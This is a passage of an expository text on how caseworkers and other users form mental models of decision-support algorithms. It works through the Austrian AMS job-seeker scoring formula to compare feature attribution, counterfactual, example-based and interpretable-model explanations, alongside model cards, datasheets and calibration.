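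Learning also depended on how reliably the rule predicted Marvin's errors. Players still improved over time when Marvin was wrong about only 85 or 70 per cent of the objects that fitted the rule and right about all the others. When he was wrong about 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the rule and 15 per cent of those that did not, the share of players who made the best choice stayed close to half. The payments may partly explain this, because accepting Marvin's answer on an object outside the rule now earned only 1 cent on average, so a player who gave up and always pressed "compute" lost very little. To remove careless answers, the researchers excluded the worst-performing quarter of the 25 players in each condition, which probably makes people look like better learners than they are.

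Users of real systems have a harder task than the players did. Players found out at once whether Marvin was right, but a caseworker may have to wait up to two years to learn whether someone in group C found lasting work. The AMS algorithm also estimates probabilities, so its errors don't follow a simple rule. If its estimates are accurate, about one in four people just below the cut-off for group C will find lasting work anyway.

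Providers can spare users some of this trial and error by telling them how well a system performs on particular kinds of cases. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) calls this information "behavior descriptions". There is still little research on the subject. According to the abstract of *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026), few earlier studies compared different patterns of AI error.

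### Five measures of understanding

Researchers have several ways to find out how accurate a mental model is. For an AMS caseworker, the questions might be these:

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Which group will the software suggest for this new client? |
| Effect of a changed input | Would this client still be in group C if she had a higher level of education? |
| Error prediction | For which clients is the software likely to be wrong? |
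| Explaining back | How does the software arrive at a group? |
| Self-rating | How well do you understand the software, on a scale from 1 to 7? |

Forward simulation is a direct test of a functional model, and it is easy to score. But a high score may mean little if one answer is much more common than the others. If the software puts 70 per cent of clients in group B, a caseworker who always answers "B" will be right 70 per cent of the time. People can also predict correctly for the wrong reasons, like the caseworker who thinks the software penalises part-time work when it penalises being a woman. Nor does forward simulation show whether users recognise bad output, because a person could perfectly predict a system that is always wrong.

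Asking the caseworker to predict the score after one input changes would expose her mistake about part-time work. She has to imagine the same client with only that input altered. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* describes this as keeping two related models in mind, one of the actual situation and one of a minimally different alternative. If the question changes the client's gender but not her part-time work, the caseworker will wrongly predict the same score. This makes the measure especially useful for legal questions about inputs. However, it tests only one change to one case, and a person may know whether each input raises or lowers the score without knowing how the inputs combine. Some changes also describe clients who could not exist, such as one who is 30 years older but still has the employment history of a school-leaver.

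Error prediction comes closest to what a user needs to judge whether a system is good. Popowski and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that it is a separate skill from forward simulation. It is hard to measure mainly because the researcher must know the right answers, which in real work may arrive late or never. An experienced caseworker may also spot errors because she knows the client well, and her success is then weak evidence of how accurate her model of the software is. Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by giving players a task they could not do themselves. The researchers inferred players' beliefs from whether they accepted Marvin's answers, so this way of measuring error prediction is close to measuring reliance.

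Explaining back is the main way to examine a structural model, and it can reveal what the other tests miss, including invented inputs and mistaken ideas about motives. But it favours people who express themselves well. Kulesza and colleagues' participants could also consult their explanation sheets while they answered, so some of the correct statements may reflect reading more than understanding. A vague answer such as "It looks at age, education and that sort of thing" is hard to mark wrong, even though it is useless for predicting a score. Schmude and colleagues divide understanding into six facets, and the ability to explain is only one of them.

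Self-ratings of understanding are the easiest measure to collect and the least reliable. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth". They asked people how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, and then had them write out how the devices worked. Afterwards, people rated their understanding lower, because trying to explain the devices had made them notice gaps in what they knew. Chromik and colleagues reported a similar effect for AI explanations in 2021. People without technical training felt that they understood a model less well after the researchers had examined their understanding.

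A caseworker who recognises every item in a list of ten inputs may likewise feel that she understands the calculation. People are also poor judges of the explanations themselves. Kulesza and colleagues asked participants to rate how accurate and how complete their explanations were. The two ratings differed by only 1.5 points on average on a 21-point scale, even in the groups whose explanations were strong in one respect and weak in the other. A provider's report that users "found the explanation clear" is therefore very weak evidence about their mental models. High self-ratings are still a useful warning sign when the other measures are low, because users who think they understand a system have no reason to ask questions about it.

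### Which algorithms people can predict

Popowski and colleagues argue that whether people can form an accurate mental model of an algorithm depends on how hard its behaviour is to grasp, not on how hard its calculations are. They disagree with the many researchers who have assumed that people cannot form accurate mental models of complex algorithms.

To form a mental model, a person has to notice what a system responds to, combine these observations into a picture, and use the picture to predict what the system will do. Popowski and colleagues attach one condition to each step. The concept behind the algorithm must be available, meaning that it comes to mind easily; compact, meaning that people can grasp it as one idea; and aligned, meaning that the person and the algorithm apply it in the same way. ("Alignment" more commonly refers to whether an AI system has the right goals.) They claim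 that people will predict an algorithm accurately if and only if it meets all three conditions.

A program that tells cats from dogs meets the conditions, even if it has millions of numerical settings. A program that tells American crows from common ravens is not available to most people, because they have no clear idea of the difference. One that flags ten unrelated breeds of dog is not compact. A program that is supposed to tell cats from dogs but often confuses them is not aligned.

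If this is right, the opacity that Burrell attributed to scale and mathematical form is a smaller obstacle than it seems. It prevents people from forming a detailed structural model, but they may still have an excellent functional one.

#### The experiment

Popowski and colleagues registered their hypothesis in advance, then tested the theory on 1,250 people in the United States. They wrote 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from Twitter/X, covering every combination of conditions met and failed, and assigned about 50 people to each. The five algorithms that met all three conditions ranked posts by number of likes, date, severe toxicity, how factual the post sounded, and quality of writing. The last three used complex language-processing models. Some of the other 20 were very simple, such as ranking posts by the number of first-person pronouns or by the share of odd digits in their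 like and view counts.

Participants first spent at least a minute studying a feed of posts that the algorithm had ranked very high or very low. They had no description of the algorithm. They then saw pairs of posts and chose which one the algorithm would rank higher. They received feedback on ten practice pairs but not on the 30 test pairs. Guessing would give 50 per cent correct answers.

Participants chose correctly 85 per cent of the time for the algorithms that met all three conditions and 54 per cent of the time for the rest. They chose correctly 79.6 per cent of the time for the least predictable algorithm that met all three conditions, and 61.6 per cent of the time for the most predictable of the others. Only the combination of all three conditions had a statistically significant effect.

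Most people who identified the right concept applied it well. Those whose description fully matched the algorithm predicted 97.5 per cent of the pairs correctly, compared with 55 per cent for those whose description was completely wrong. But only 133 of the 1,250 participants gave a description that matched fully or closely, and 125 of those 133 had an algorithm that met all the conditions. The other participants mostly relied on whatever was easy to see. Among people whose algorithm did not use likes, views or similar counts, 44 per cent believed that it did. When practice pairs contradicted their idea, many added more features without working out how they fitted together.

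About 8 per cent of participants got at least 80 per cent of the pairs right although the model they described matched the algorithm poorly or not at all. One woman put the shorter post on top every time and scored 87 per cent. Her algorithm compared likes, retweets and views, and shorter posts happened to do well on that formula. Such a coincidence would be harmless in a feed, but in an employment office it could hide an algorithm's use of gender.

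#### How strong the evidence is

The gap between 85 and 54 per cent is large, and it is persuasive that people could predict some complex algorithms but not some simple ones. The claim that the three conditions are necessary and sufficient is harder to establish. The researchers themselves decided which algorithms met which conditions, and they acknowledge that the conditions are matters of degree. Two algorithms that failed a condition still reached slightly more than 60 per cent.

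An earlier version of the study also partly contradicted the theory. Participants predicted an algorithm that divided likes by views better than the theory implied, since the researchers had classed it as not compact. The researchers found that participants were using other features that happened to give similar rankings. When a follow-up used posts without these coincidences, accuracy fell. The researchers then dropped that algorithm and two others, doubled the number of algorithms and ran the experiment again. They disclose all of this, and their explanation is plausible. But they chose the final algorithms with the earlier results in mind, so the final test supports the theory less strongly than a first attempt would have.

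### From social media feeds to decision support

Popowski and colleagues tested only feeds and recommend further studies in fields such as hiring and insurance. Users of decision-support systems have some advantages over the study's participants. A caseworker sees a system's output every day for months, rather than for 20 minutes. Professional training may also make more concepts compact. In the researchers' example, a physician sees one disorder where a layperson sees a list of symptoms.

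The choice of test pairs has the opposite effect. Each pair combined a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth. The equivalent for the AMS would be to ask caseworkers whether a recent graduate with steady work or someone unemployed for years has the better score. They would probably do well, but they need their judgement most for people near the cut-offs, and the experiment included no comparable cases.

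The AMS algorithm would probably count as available, because caseworkers often think about job prospects, and perhaps as compact, because its ten inputs all feed into that one idea. Its alignment is more doubtful, because a caseworker's idea of good prospects includes motivation and housing, which the software ignored, and may not include the rule that care obligations count only for women. Caseworkers who weren't told about such differences would mispredict the software for clients whose scores depended on them.

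Alignment also creates a problem for decision support that matters little in a social media feed. People find an aligned system easy to predict because they can ask themselves what they would decide. But organisations often buy decision support hoping it will notice things their staff do not. If Rosemary's expert system always agreed with her, she could predict it perfectly but would have no use for it, except perhaps to save time. She also could not detect the errors it shared with her, because she would be using only her own judgement to predict its recommendations. Popowski and colleagues accept that predicting errors and explaining them are different tasks from the one they set, and that detecting errors often requires some knowledge of a system's internals.

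## Explanations of a single recommendation

Users usually want to know why the software produced a particular result for the person whose file they have open, and they seldom study the whole system. Researchers call an explanation of a single result a local explanation. The AMS algorithm is a convenient example because part of its formula is public, so anyone can work out a score by hand and then explain it in four different ways.

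### One job-seeker's score

Maria, an invented job-seeker, is 42 and Austrian. She finished an apprenticeship, works in services and looks after a young child. She has no health impairment and lives in a district that the AMS places in the third of its five types of regional labour market. She was employed on more than three-quarters of the days in the past four years. She registered as unemployed once in that time, for less than six months, and attended no AMS programme.

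*Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018), the first concept paper from Synthesis, gave an illustrative set of weights for the short-term estimate at the start of a case, for people with a complete employment record. Each weight measures a difference from a base group of Austrian men under 30 with no more than compulsory schooling, who work in services, live in the most favourable type of district, and have steady employment, no earlier unemployment, no impairment and no care obligations.

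| Input | Maria's value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | Base group | +0.10 |
| Gender | Woman | −0.14 |
| Age | 30 to 49 | −0.13 |
| Education | Apprenticeship | +0.28 |
| Care obligations | Yes | −0.15 |
| Regional labour market | Type 3 | −0.18 |
| Earlier unemployment | In one of the past four years | +0.65 |
| Citizenship, health, occupation, days in work | Same as the base group | 0 |
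| **Sum** | | **+0.43** |

The sum is a log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that Maria will find at least 90 days of work within seven months. The software converts it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.43)) = 0.61

Group A requires a chance above 66 per cent, which corresponds to a sum of about 0.66. Maria's chance is 61 per cent, so she does not qualify. She almost certainly belongs in group B rather than C, since somebody with a 61 per cent chance of 90 days' work in seven months is unlikely to have less than a 25 per cent chance of 180 days in two years. But her caseworker could not confirm that from the published figures, because the choice between B and C depends on the long-term estimate, and the paper does not include its weights. The AMS (2019) told the digital rights group epicenter.works that documenting the other models in detail would cost about 4,500 euros.

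### Reading the formula

A caseworker with the table of weights can work out the score for any client, see what would happen if an entry changed, and notice when an entry is wrong. The table gives her a structural mental model, which the other kinds of explanation only partly provide.

She can also check what others tell her about the system. In its letter, the AMS defended the use of age and health with the example of a 52-year-old graduate who loses his job after an illness. The AMS wrote that his long career and high level of education would give him excellent chances if the software ignored his age and illness. The published weights don't support this. An Austrian man with a degree, steady employment and no earlier unemployment gets 53 per cent in the most favourable type of district, even if the software treats him as healthy and under 30. He would get 57 per cent if he worked in production,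 still well short of group A.

Some of the weights look odd. A degree adds 0.01 to the score, while an apprenticeship adds 0.28. Earlier unemployment raises the score by 0.65 if it occurred in one of the past four years, 1.19 if in two, and 1.98 if in three or four, probably because people with frequent short gaps between jobs, such as seasonal workers, tend to go back to work quickly. Long spells of unemployment lower the score by 0.80. A caseworker who sees only "earlier unemployment: +0.65" could easily take it for a mistake, which is the kind of misjudgement Selbst and Barocas warned about.

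A caseworker can read the formula correctly and still misunderstand it if she takes +0.28 as the benefit of sending someone on an apprenticeship. The regression estimates who finds work, not who benefits from training. Some of the +0.28 may come from the contacts or choice of trade of people who have done an apprenticeship.

An explanation is also true only of the version of the model it describes. The AMS later documented a more detailed version of the short-term estimate with 371 terms, many of them interactions, which let the weight of one attribute depend on others. In that version Maria's chance is 57 per cent. Being a woman lowers her score, but it slightly raises the score of somebody who otherwise matches the base group, so gender no longer has a single effect. The model is still a logistic regression with every weight visible, but few caseworkers could follow the calculation without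 a computer.

### Feature attribution

When a model is too complicated to read, a program can still estimate how much each input raised or lowered a particular output. The best-known method comes from a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley on how to share the winnings of a game among players who earned them together. Here the inputs are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the client's score and the score of a comparison person or group.

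The method starts with the comparison person and replaces his values with the client's, one input at a time, noting how much the output moves at each step. Since the size of a step can depend on the order, the method averages over all possible orders. For input *i* out of *n* inputs, the Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that does not include *i*. The term *v(S)* is the model's output when the inputs in *S* have the client's values and all others have the comparison person's values. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

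Suppose a client differs from the AMS base group only in having an apprenticeship and one earlier spell of unemployment. The base group's chance is 52.5 per cent and his is 73.7 per cent, which leaves 21.2 percentage points to divide between the two attributes. The apprenticeship adds 6.9 points if it is counted first, but only 5.8 if it is counted after the earlier unemployment, because the same weight changes a probability less the further that probability is from 50 per cent. The average, 6.3 points, is the Shapley value of the apprenticeship. The same procedure gives 14.9 points for the earlier unemployment, and the two values add up to the whole difference.

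For a linear sum the order makes no difference, and the formula shrinks to

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − rᵢ)

where *wᵢ* is the weight, *xᵢ* the client's value and *rᵢ* the comparison value. If the comparison is with a whole group, *rᵢ* is the group's average. For example, being a woman contributes −0.14 to Maria's log-odds in comparison with a group of men, −0.07 in comparison with a group that is half women, and nothing in comparison with a group of women.

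The choice of comparison can even reverse an explanation. The table below explains Maria's score in two columns. One compares her with the base group, which Schmude and colleagues call the "standard group". The other compares her with a 55-year-old woman who has no care obligations, was unemployed in two of the past four years and otherwise has the same record as Maria.

| Input | Compared with the base group | Compared with the woman of 55 |
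|---|---|---|
| Gender | −0.14 | 0 |
| Age | −0.13 | +0.57 |
| Education | +0.28 | 0 |
| Care obligations | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Regional labour market | −0.18 | 0 |
| Earlier unemployment | +0.65 | −0.54 |
| **Difference in log-odds** | **+0.33** | **−0.12** |

Maria's age counts against her in one column and strongly for her in the other. Both columns are correct because they compare her with different groups, and the model gives her 61 per cent in both. A caseworker who sees a bar chart without a label for the comparison group can't tell which comparison it shows. Whoever configures the software can also remove gender's contribution from the chart by comparing women only with women.

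A clearly labelled feature attribution gives the caseworker a quick idea of which inputs mattered for this client, and in which direction. She learns little from it about how the inputs combine in other cases, or how close the client is to a cut-off.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the inputs that would have altered the result. Maria needs about 0.23 more to reach group A. No longer having care obligations would add 0.15, being under 30 would add 0.13, and living in the most favourable type of district would add 0.18, so none of these changes would be enough alone.

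Changing Maria's gender is enough to move her to group A. The weight for being a woman is only −0.14, but the AMS counted care obligations only for women, so a man with the same child and career would avoid both deductions. His sum would be 0.72 and his chance 67 per cent. Feature attribution makes this hard to see because it lists gender and care obligations as separate, modest items. The counterfactual shows the caseworker that the two together determine Maria's group, which is relevant to judging whether the system is legal.

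Only one other input could move Maria into group A by itself. If she had been unemployed in two of the past four years instead of one, her chance would be 73 per cent. This would be absurd as advice to a job-seeker, but the caseworker can use it to decide which part of the record to check, because a single missing spell of unemployment would change her group.

The "smallest" change can be defined in several ways. Changing gender is the smallest by number of inputs changed. Measured in log-odds, being under 30 without care obligations is a slightly smaller change (0.28 against 0.29). A designer might also allow only changes that a client could make, which would rule out age and gender, and therefore the most informative answer. Each definition produces a true statement about the model, but the user normally sees only one of these statements.

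A counterfactual explanation doesn't show the caseworker how much the other inputs contributed, or whether a change would be good for the client. Under the AMS plan, group A would receive less support than group B, so a man with Maria's record would have had better predicted odds but received fewer courses. Schmude and colleagues note that, in theory, deductions for disadvantaged groups could bring them more help. But the same deduction can move a weaker candidate from B into C. In the 371-term version, a man with Maria's record gets 64 per cent, so changing Maria's gender would no longer move her into group A.

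### Similar past cases

An explanation can also consist of examples, showing the caseworker past clients who resembled Maria and what happened to them. The AMS model suits this kind of explanation because all its inputs are categories. According to Holl and colleagues, there are 81,000 possible combinations, and everyone with the same combination gets the same score. They also describe calculating the share of people with each combination who found work.

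Unlike weights and counterfactuals, this would show the caseworker that the software cannot distinguish Maria from anyone else with the same entries, however different their motivation or housing, and that outcomes varied among similar people. If six of ten similar women found work, the caseworker can see that four did not, which is easy to forget when looking at "61 per cent".

But there may be few similar cases to show. The published figures for people with a complete record at the start of a case are based on about 440,000 cases, an average of five to six per combination. Those figures already exclude combinations with fewer than ten cases. Even ten cases allow only a rough estimate. If six out of ten people found work, the true rate for such people could plausibly be anywhere between about 26 and 88 per cent.

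The obvious remedy is to relax the definition of "similar", for instance by ignoring the type of district. But someone then has to decide which differences don't matter, and the answer will depend on that decision. If the screen shows only three or four examples, who picks them also matters, because three successes would leave a very different impression from three failures.

### Errors, targets and groups

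Even with all four explanations, Maria's caseworker would not know how often the software is wrong about people like Maria. Holl and colleagues report that about 80 per cent of the cases in the range for group A, and 85 per cent of those in the range for group C, turned out as predicted. They give no figure for group B. The AMS told epicenter.works that people in this group receive neither a positive nor a negative prediction, so there is nothing to falsify. It added that accuracy was above 75 per cent in the top and bottom thirds of the scale but fell steadily towards the middle. Maria is close to the middle. Similar past cases would give her caseworker some idea of the errors there, but only if the display included enough of them and showed their outcomes.

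Maria also wouldn't learn from any of the four explanations what the software counts as success, because they explain her score without explaining what it predicts. According to the letter from the AMS, part-time jobs count if they are unsubsidised and carry full social insurance. Her score of 61 per cent could therefore refer to a job that doesn't pay her rent.

A single case also doesn't show the algorithm's effect on groups. Holl and colleagues report that 39 per cent of men's cases with a complete record fell in the range for group A at the start, compared with 21 per cent of women's. A caseworker could not infer this gap from a deduction of 0.14 on one woman's file, because the gap also reflects care obligations, career histories and other inputs that differ between men and women.

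The same scores, with the same explanations, can narrow or widen the gap in long-term unemployment between women and men, depending on how an organisation uses them. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023) shows this with a deliberately simple model of a labour market in which half of all people become long-term unemployed and the rate is 12 percentage points higher for women than for men. A "Flemish-style" policy, which gives training places to those at highest risk, narrows the gap to 4 points and leaves total long-term unemployment unchanged. An "Austrian-style" policy, which concentrates on people at medium risk, reduces the total slightly, to 49 per cent, but widens the gap to 17 points. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts for Austria.

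### When attribution methods disagree

With the AMS formula, anybody can check an explanation against the weights. Users of more complex models usually can't, so it matters whether different attribution methods give the same answer. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 said they almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. One interviewee recalled a loan refusal for which one method listed bankruptcy as a reason for refusal and another as a reason against it.

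The interviewees minded if two methods differed on the most important inputs, their order or their direction, but not if they only produced different numbers, since their scales differ. The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* inputs that two explanations have in common. If two methods each name five inputs and three are the same, feature agreement is 3/5.

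Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods. One of their datasets had seven inputs for each of 4,937 defendants, along with the high-risk or low-risk label that COMPAS had given them. For a neural network trained on these data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning that inputs one method ranked near the top tended to be near the bottom for the other. The methods disagreed at least as much about the neural network as about a logistic regression, and they disagreed more on credit data with 20 inputs. On images, the two methods that split a picture into the same regions mostly agreed.

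Part of the disagreement has a harmless cause, which is that the methods measure different things. In the AMS formula, the weight for a health impairment is −0.67, and Maria has no impairment. A method that measures how sensitive the score is to each input gives −0.67 for health. One that multiplies the weight by the client's value gives zero, because Maria's value for impairment is zero. A Shapley value that compares her with a group in which one person in five has an impairment gives +0.13, because she is healthier than the group's average. All three figures are correct. This is consistent with the experiment, in which methods based on sensitivity alone agreed with each other, as did methods that take the input's value into account, but the two groups disagreed.

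That explanation won't cover every case. Several of these methods are approximations, and Krishna and colleagues suggest that the approximations get worse as models become more complex, so different methods may be wrong in different ways. Outside the laboratory, there is usually no known right answer to compare them with.

When researchers showed data scientists and academics pairs of conflicting explanations, 86 per cent of responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite explanation method, or amounted to not knowing what to do. A caseworker is in an even weaker position, because her screen will probably show only one method's explanation and she will never learn that another method would have contradicted it.

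One response is to train models so that attribution methods agree about them more often. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a way to do this that lets the developer adjust the degree of agreement. This would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both misdescribe the model. Researchers are still examining how to test such explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), for example, audits the benchmarks for Shapley explanations in high-stakes settings, with human users in mind.

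### What people do with a model they can read

If explanations of complex models are unreliable, the natural alternative is a model that users can read for themselves. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) tested what people gain from such a model in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model.

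Each participant saw a model that used either two inputs (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, with its weights either visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same rounded predictions, except for one apartment where the two-input and eight-input models' predictions differed. Any other difference in behaviour therefore had to come from how the model was presented. For each apartment in the main test, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

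The forward simulation results were as expected. People who saw the two-input model with its weights guessed its predictions best. Those who saw all eight inputs with their weights did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights.

People with the clear two-input model were better at working out what it would predict, but on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the opaque eight-input model. Participants in every group would have done better, on average, by accepting the model's figure.

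The experiment also included apartments on which the model was badly wrong. The model added 350,000 dollars for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction for an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was far too high. People who could see the model's weights, and so could see why it was wrong, corrected its prediction less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

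In a third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who could see its weights did not correct it less than those who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the display of weights had distracted people from how unusual the apartment was. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, people who could see the weights again corrected the model less. The warning removed this difference and led people to correct the model more. This is good but indirect evidence of information overload, since nobody measured what participants were looking at.

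The experiments used online workers with no particular knowledge of property, short sessions and only one kind of model. A caseworker who has used the same ten inputs for a year may not find them distracting, but she also has a client in front of her and others waiting. The remedies would suit her as well as anyone. She could record her own judgement before seeing the score, and the tool could flag unusual cases and show the weights only when she clicks for them. The researchers recommend these as ideas to test, because their experiments did not try them in real work.

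### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that explaining opaque, or "black box", models after the fact is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do great harm. She thinks organisations should instead use models that are interpretable from the start when decisions seriously affect people's lives. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), she proposes that nobody should use a black box for such decisions unless they can prove that no interpretable model comes close to it in accuracy. If lawmakers adopted this rule, organisations would rarely be able to use black boxes for high-stakes decisions.

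There is a simple argument for using interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. If an explanation matched a black box in every case, it would be a readable model that does the same job, and nobody would need the black box. If it doesn't match in every case, it is sometimes wrong, and the user can't tell when. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its explanation is the calculation itself.

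The downside of Rudin's rule depends on how much accuracy organisations would give up by following it. Krishna and colleagues write that complex models are often more accurate than simpler ones, while Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite evidence that simple models can be just as accurate. Both can be true, because the difference in accuracy varies with the data. The rule deals with this by putting the burden of proof on the organisation that wants the black box. That seems right, because a job-seeker or a defendant has no means of building a rival model.

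A more serious objection is that the people who use a model may not understand it, even if its form is simple. The eight-input model in the apartment experiments was as interpretable as a model can be, yet participants were worst at predicting its outputs. Popowski and colleagues (2026) also found that people can predict some complex algorithms better than some simple ones, although their participants had to infer the rules from examples and could not read a formula.

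Much of Rudin's case still holds despite this objection. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could devise their misleading apartments only because they saw from the weights that the model overvalued bathrooms, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box. Specialists with time to study the weights found a fault that people pricing one apartment after another overlooked. Similarly, an outsider could discover from the AMS weights that the algorithm would put a father with Maria's record in a different group. An employment office that chose an interpretable model for this reason would still need someone to study the weights and tell the caseworker what they found before she opens the next file.

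## Information about the system as a whole

The four explanations of Maria's score left out what the software counts as success, how often it is wrong, and which people it is wrong about. These facts hardly change from one client to the next, so the AMS could have given them to Maria's caseworker once, before she opened any client's file. The caseworker also needed to know what the system was for, which records Synthesis had used to build it, where it tended to fail, and whom to ask when a score looked wrong.

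### Model cards

Mitchell and colleagues designed a standard form for such facts in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). A model card is a short document that a provider publishes along with a model. It has nine sections, most of which *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) explains in a sentence each. No card exists for the AMS algorithm, but the published information would fill part of one:

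| Section | What the provider enters | What a card for the AMS algorithm could contain |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, contact for questions | Synthesis; 96 logistic regressions |
| Intended use | Purposes, users, and uses that are out of scope | Helping caseworkers assess job prospects; out of scope: estimating who would benefit from a course |
| Factors | Groups of people, instruments and surroundings that may affect performance | Gender, age, region, completeness of the employment record |
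| Metrics | Performance measures and decision thresholds | Precision; cut-offs at 66 and 25 per cent |
| Evaluation data | The data used to test the model | Past cases with known outcomes |
| Training data | The same details for the data used to build it | Records of past job-seekers, with a definition of "migration background" |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Precision for all populations, of which Synthesis published nine |
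| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, foreseen risks and what the provider did about them | The use of gender, health and care obligations |
| Caveats and recommendations | Concerns that fit nowhere else | The score ignores debts, addiction, motivation and housing |

The entry on out-of-scope uses might have been the most useful to a caseworker and the hardest to get. If Synthesis had written that the score did not estimate who would benefit from a course, it would have contradicted the AMS's reason for moving training money away from groups A and C, and few firms would contradict a client like that.

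Results need to be reported for combinations of factors, such as sex and age, because the average for each factor can hide them. A model could be correct for 80 per cent of women and 80 per cent of people over 50, but for only 60 per cent of women over 50. A caseworker who read only the separate figures would trust the model too much when working with women over 50.

*"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) quotes the aim of model cards as serving "developers, regulators, and downstream users alike". A list of training parameters can help an engineer choose between two models, but it probably won't help a caseworker. The original proposal included sample cards for a smile detector and a program that detects toxic comments, neither of which is used to advise an official about a person. A card also describes a model apart from any workplace, so a caseworker can't learn from it what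 her own office does with a low score. For language models, whose uses are much harder to list in advance, some developers also publish long documents about how they want the models to behave.

### Datasheets

Electronic components come with a datasheet that gives their operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the same for the data used to build models. Their questionnaire covers a dataset from its origin to its maintenance.

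The dataset's documentation begins with motivation: who created the dataset, for what task, and who paid. Under composition, the makers state what one record represents, how many records there are, and whether they are all the cases or a sample. If the data describe people, the makers also say whether the dataset identifies groups, for instance by gender or race. Under collection process, they explain how they acquired the data and who did the work. *A Capability Maturity Model for Urban Dataset Meta-data* (2024) reprints many of the documentation questions, including one on how much crowdworkers earned. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists another, on whether the information came from the people themselves or from third parties.

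The preprocessing section covers cleaning and labelling. The uses section covers what others have already done with the data and whether anything about its composition could affect future uses. The distribution and maintenance sections cover who may have the data and who corrects it.

A datasheet is useful to a caseworker mainly because it shows whose records the software learned from. If every record dates from years of falling unemployment, she has reason to doubt high scores in a recession. If the records show only jobs in Austria, someone who worked steadily in Germany will look long-term unemployed to the software. The caseworker could not discover either fact by studying the software's weights.

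### Calibration

Maria's 61 per cent looks like a measure of how confident the software is. Her caseworker can take it at face value only if the software is calibrated, which means that among all the clients who get 61 per cent, about 61 in 100 do find work. An office can check this by grouping past clients by score and counting. Suppose it does so for 1,000 people:

| Score | Clients | Found work | Actual share | Gap |
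|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 20% | 0 points |
| 40% | 300 | 120 | 40% | 0 points |
| 60% | 300 | 150 | 50% | 10 points |
| 80% | 200 | 130 | 65% | 15 points |

The software is calibrated for low scores and overconfident about high ones. A caseworker who knows this can read "80 per cent" as roughly 65. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps and weights them by the number of clients:

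(200 × 0 + 300 × 0 + 300 × 10 + 200 × 15) / 1,000 = 6 points

The summary is less useful to her than the table, because no client in the example has a gap of 6 points.

Even the row for 40 per cent, where the predicted and actual rates match, may be inaccurate for men and women separately. Suppose it contains 200 men, of whom 90 found work, and 100 women, of whom 30 did. The software then underrates the men, whose actual rate is 45 per cent, and overrates the women, whose actual rate is 30 per cent. These errors cancel out in the combined rate, so the office also has to check calibration by group.

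A well-calibrated score can also be uninformative. Since 440 of the 1,000 clients found work, a program that gave every client a score of 44 per cent would be perfectly calibrated overall but no help in judging any one of them.

The published figures for the AMS algorithm don't show whether it was calibrated. Holl and colleagues' figure of 80 per cent for group A covers everyone with a score of 66 or more. To check the calibration, a caseworker would need the average score in that group. If the average was about 80, the scores were right on the whole, and if it was 90, they were too high.

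### Training before use

Users may never read a model card, so an organisation may do better to teach them the main facts before they start using the system. In *"Hello AI"* (2019), Carrie Cai and colleagues studied what such training should contain. They interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them the predictions of a neural network that assessed prostate tissue for cancer.

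Besides the reasons for a particular prediction, the pathologists wanted to know the assistant's known strengths and weaknesses, what its designers had optimised it for, and what Cai and colleagues call its subjective point of view. Pathologists disagree about borderline tissue, and some habitually grade higher than others. A doctor who knows that a colleague is strict can allow for that when she reads his opinion, and the participants wanted to do the same with the software. An accuracy figure alone wouldn't let them, because a strict assistant and a lenient one can be wrong equally often.

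In these interviews, doctors said what information they wanted, so the results don't show whether it would have improved their diagnoses. Later experiments come closer to answering that by teaching people a system's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong.

In *Teaching Humans When to Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) had online workers practise on selected questions with an AI's help and write their own rules about when to trust it. Workers who drew the right lessons did better afterwards, but people can study well-chosen examples and still take the wrong rule from them. One remedy is to state the rule outright. The 2023 study of "behavior descriptions", which tell people how an AI performs on particular kinds of case, tested 225 people as they judged reviews, satellite images and birds. The descriptions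 could raise accuracy by helping people notice the AI's failures and by leading them to rely on it more where it was strong.

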